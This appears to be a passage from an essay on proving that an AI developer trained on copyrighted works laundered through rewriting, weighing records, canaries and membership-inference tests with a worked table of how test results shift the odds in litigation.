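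Records can establish facts that behavioural tests can't. An email about avoiding detection is evidence of intent, and a rewriting script links each surrogate to its original. But records can be incomplete or false, and a developer that planned ahead may never have created them. A random canary doesn't depend on the developer's honesty, and its false positive rate is known in advance, so it could be strong evidence if it survived the rewriting.

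Other tests are more useful in combination with documents. Mukherjee and Chang call membership tests "corroborative, not dispositive" because of their known error rates, which is generous, since the rate for somebody else's model is usually unknown. Suppose that it really is 1%, and that the test catches 7% of works after laundering, about what the reference-model test managed on paraphrased medical abstracts under LoRA. A positive result then multiplies the odds of copying by seven:

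| Chance of copying, judged from the documents | After a positive test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 5% |
| 30% | 75% | 29% |
| 50% | 88% | 48% |

A rights holder with almost no other evidence would still lose after a positive test, but one with a plausible paper trail would win. A negative result would hardly help the developer.

Even a weak test might be useful at the start of a lawsuit, when the rights holder needs only a plausible claim to reach discovery. Unlike the artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a rights holder whose work was laundered won't have search results to point to, so a positive behavioural test may be the best available reason for a judge to let the case continue and order the developer to open its files.
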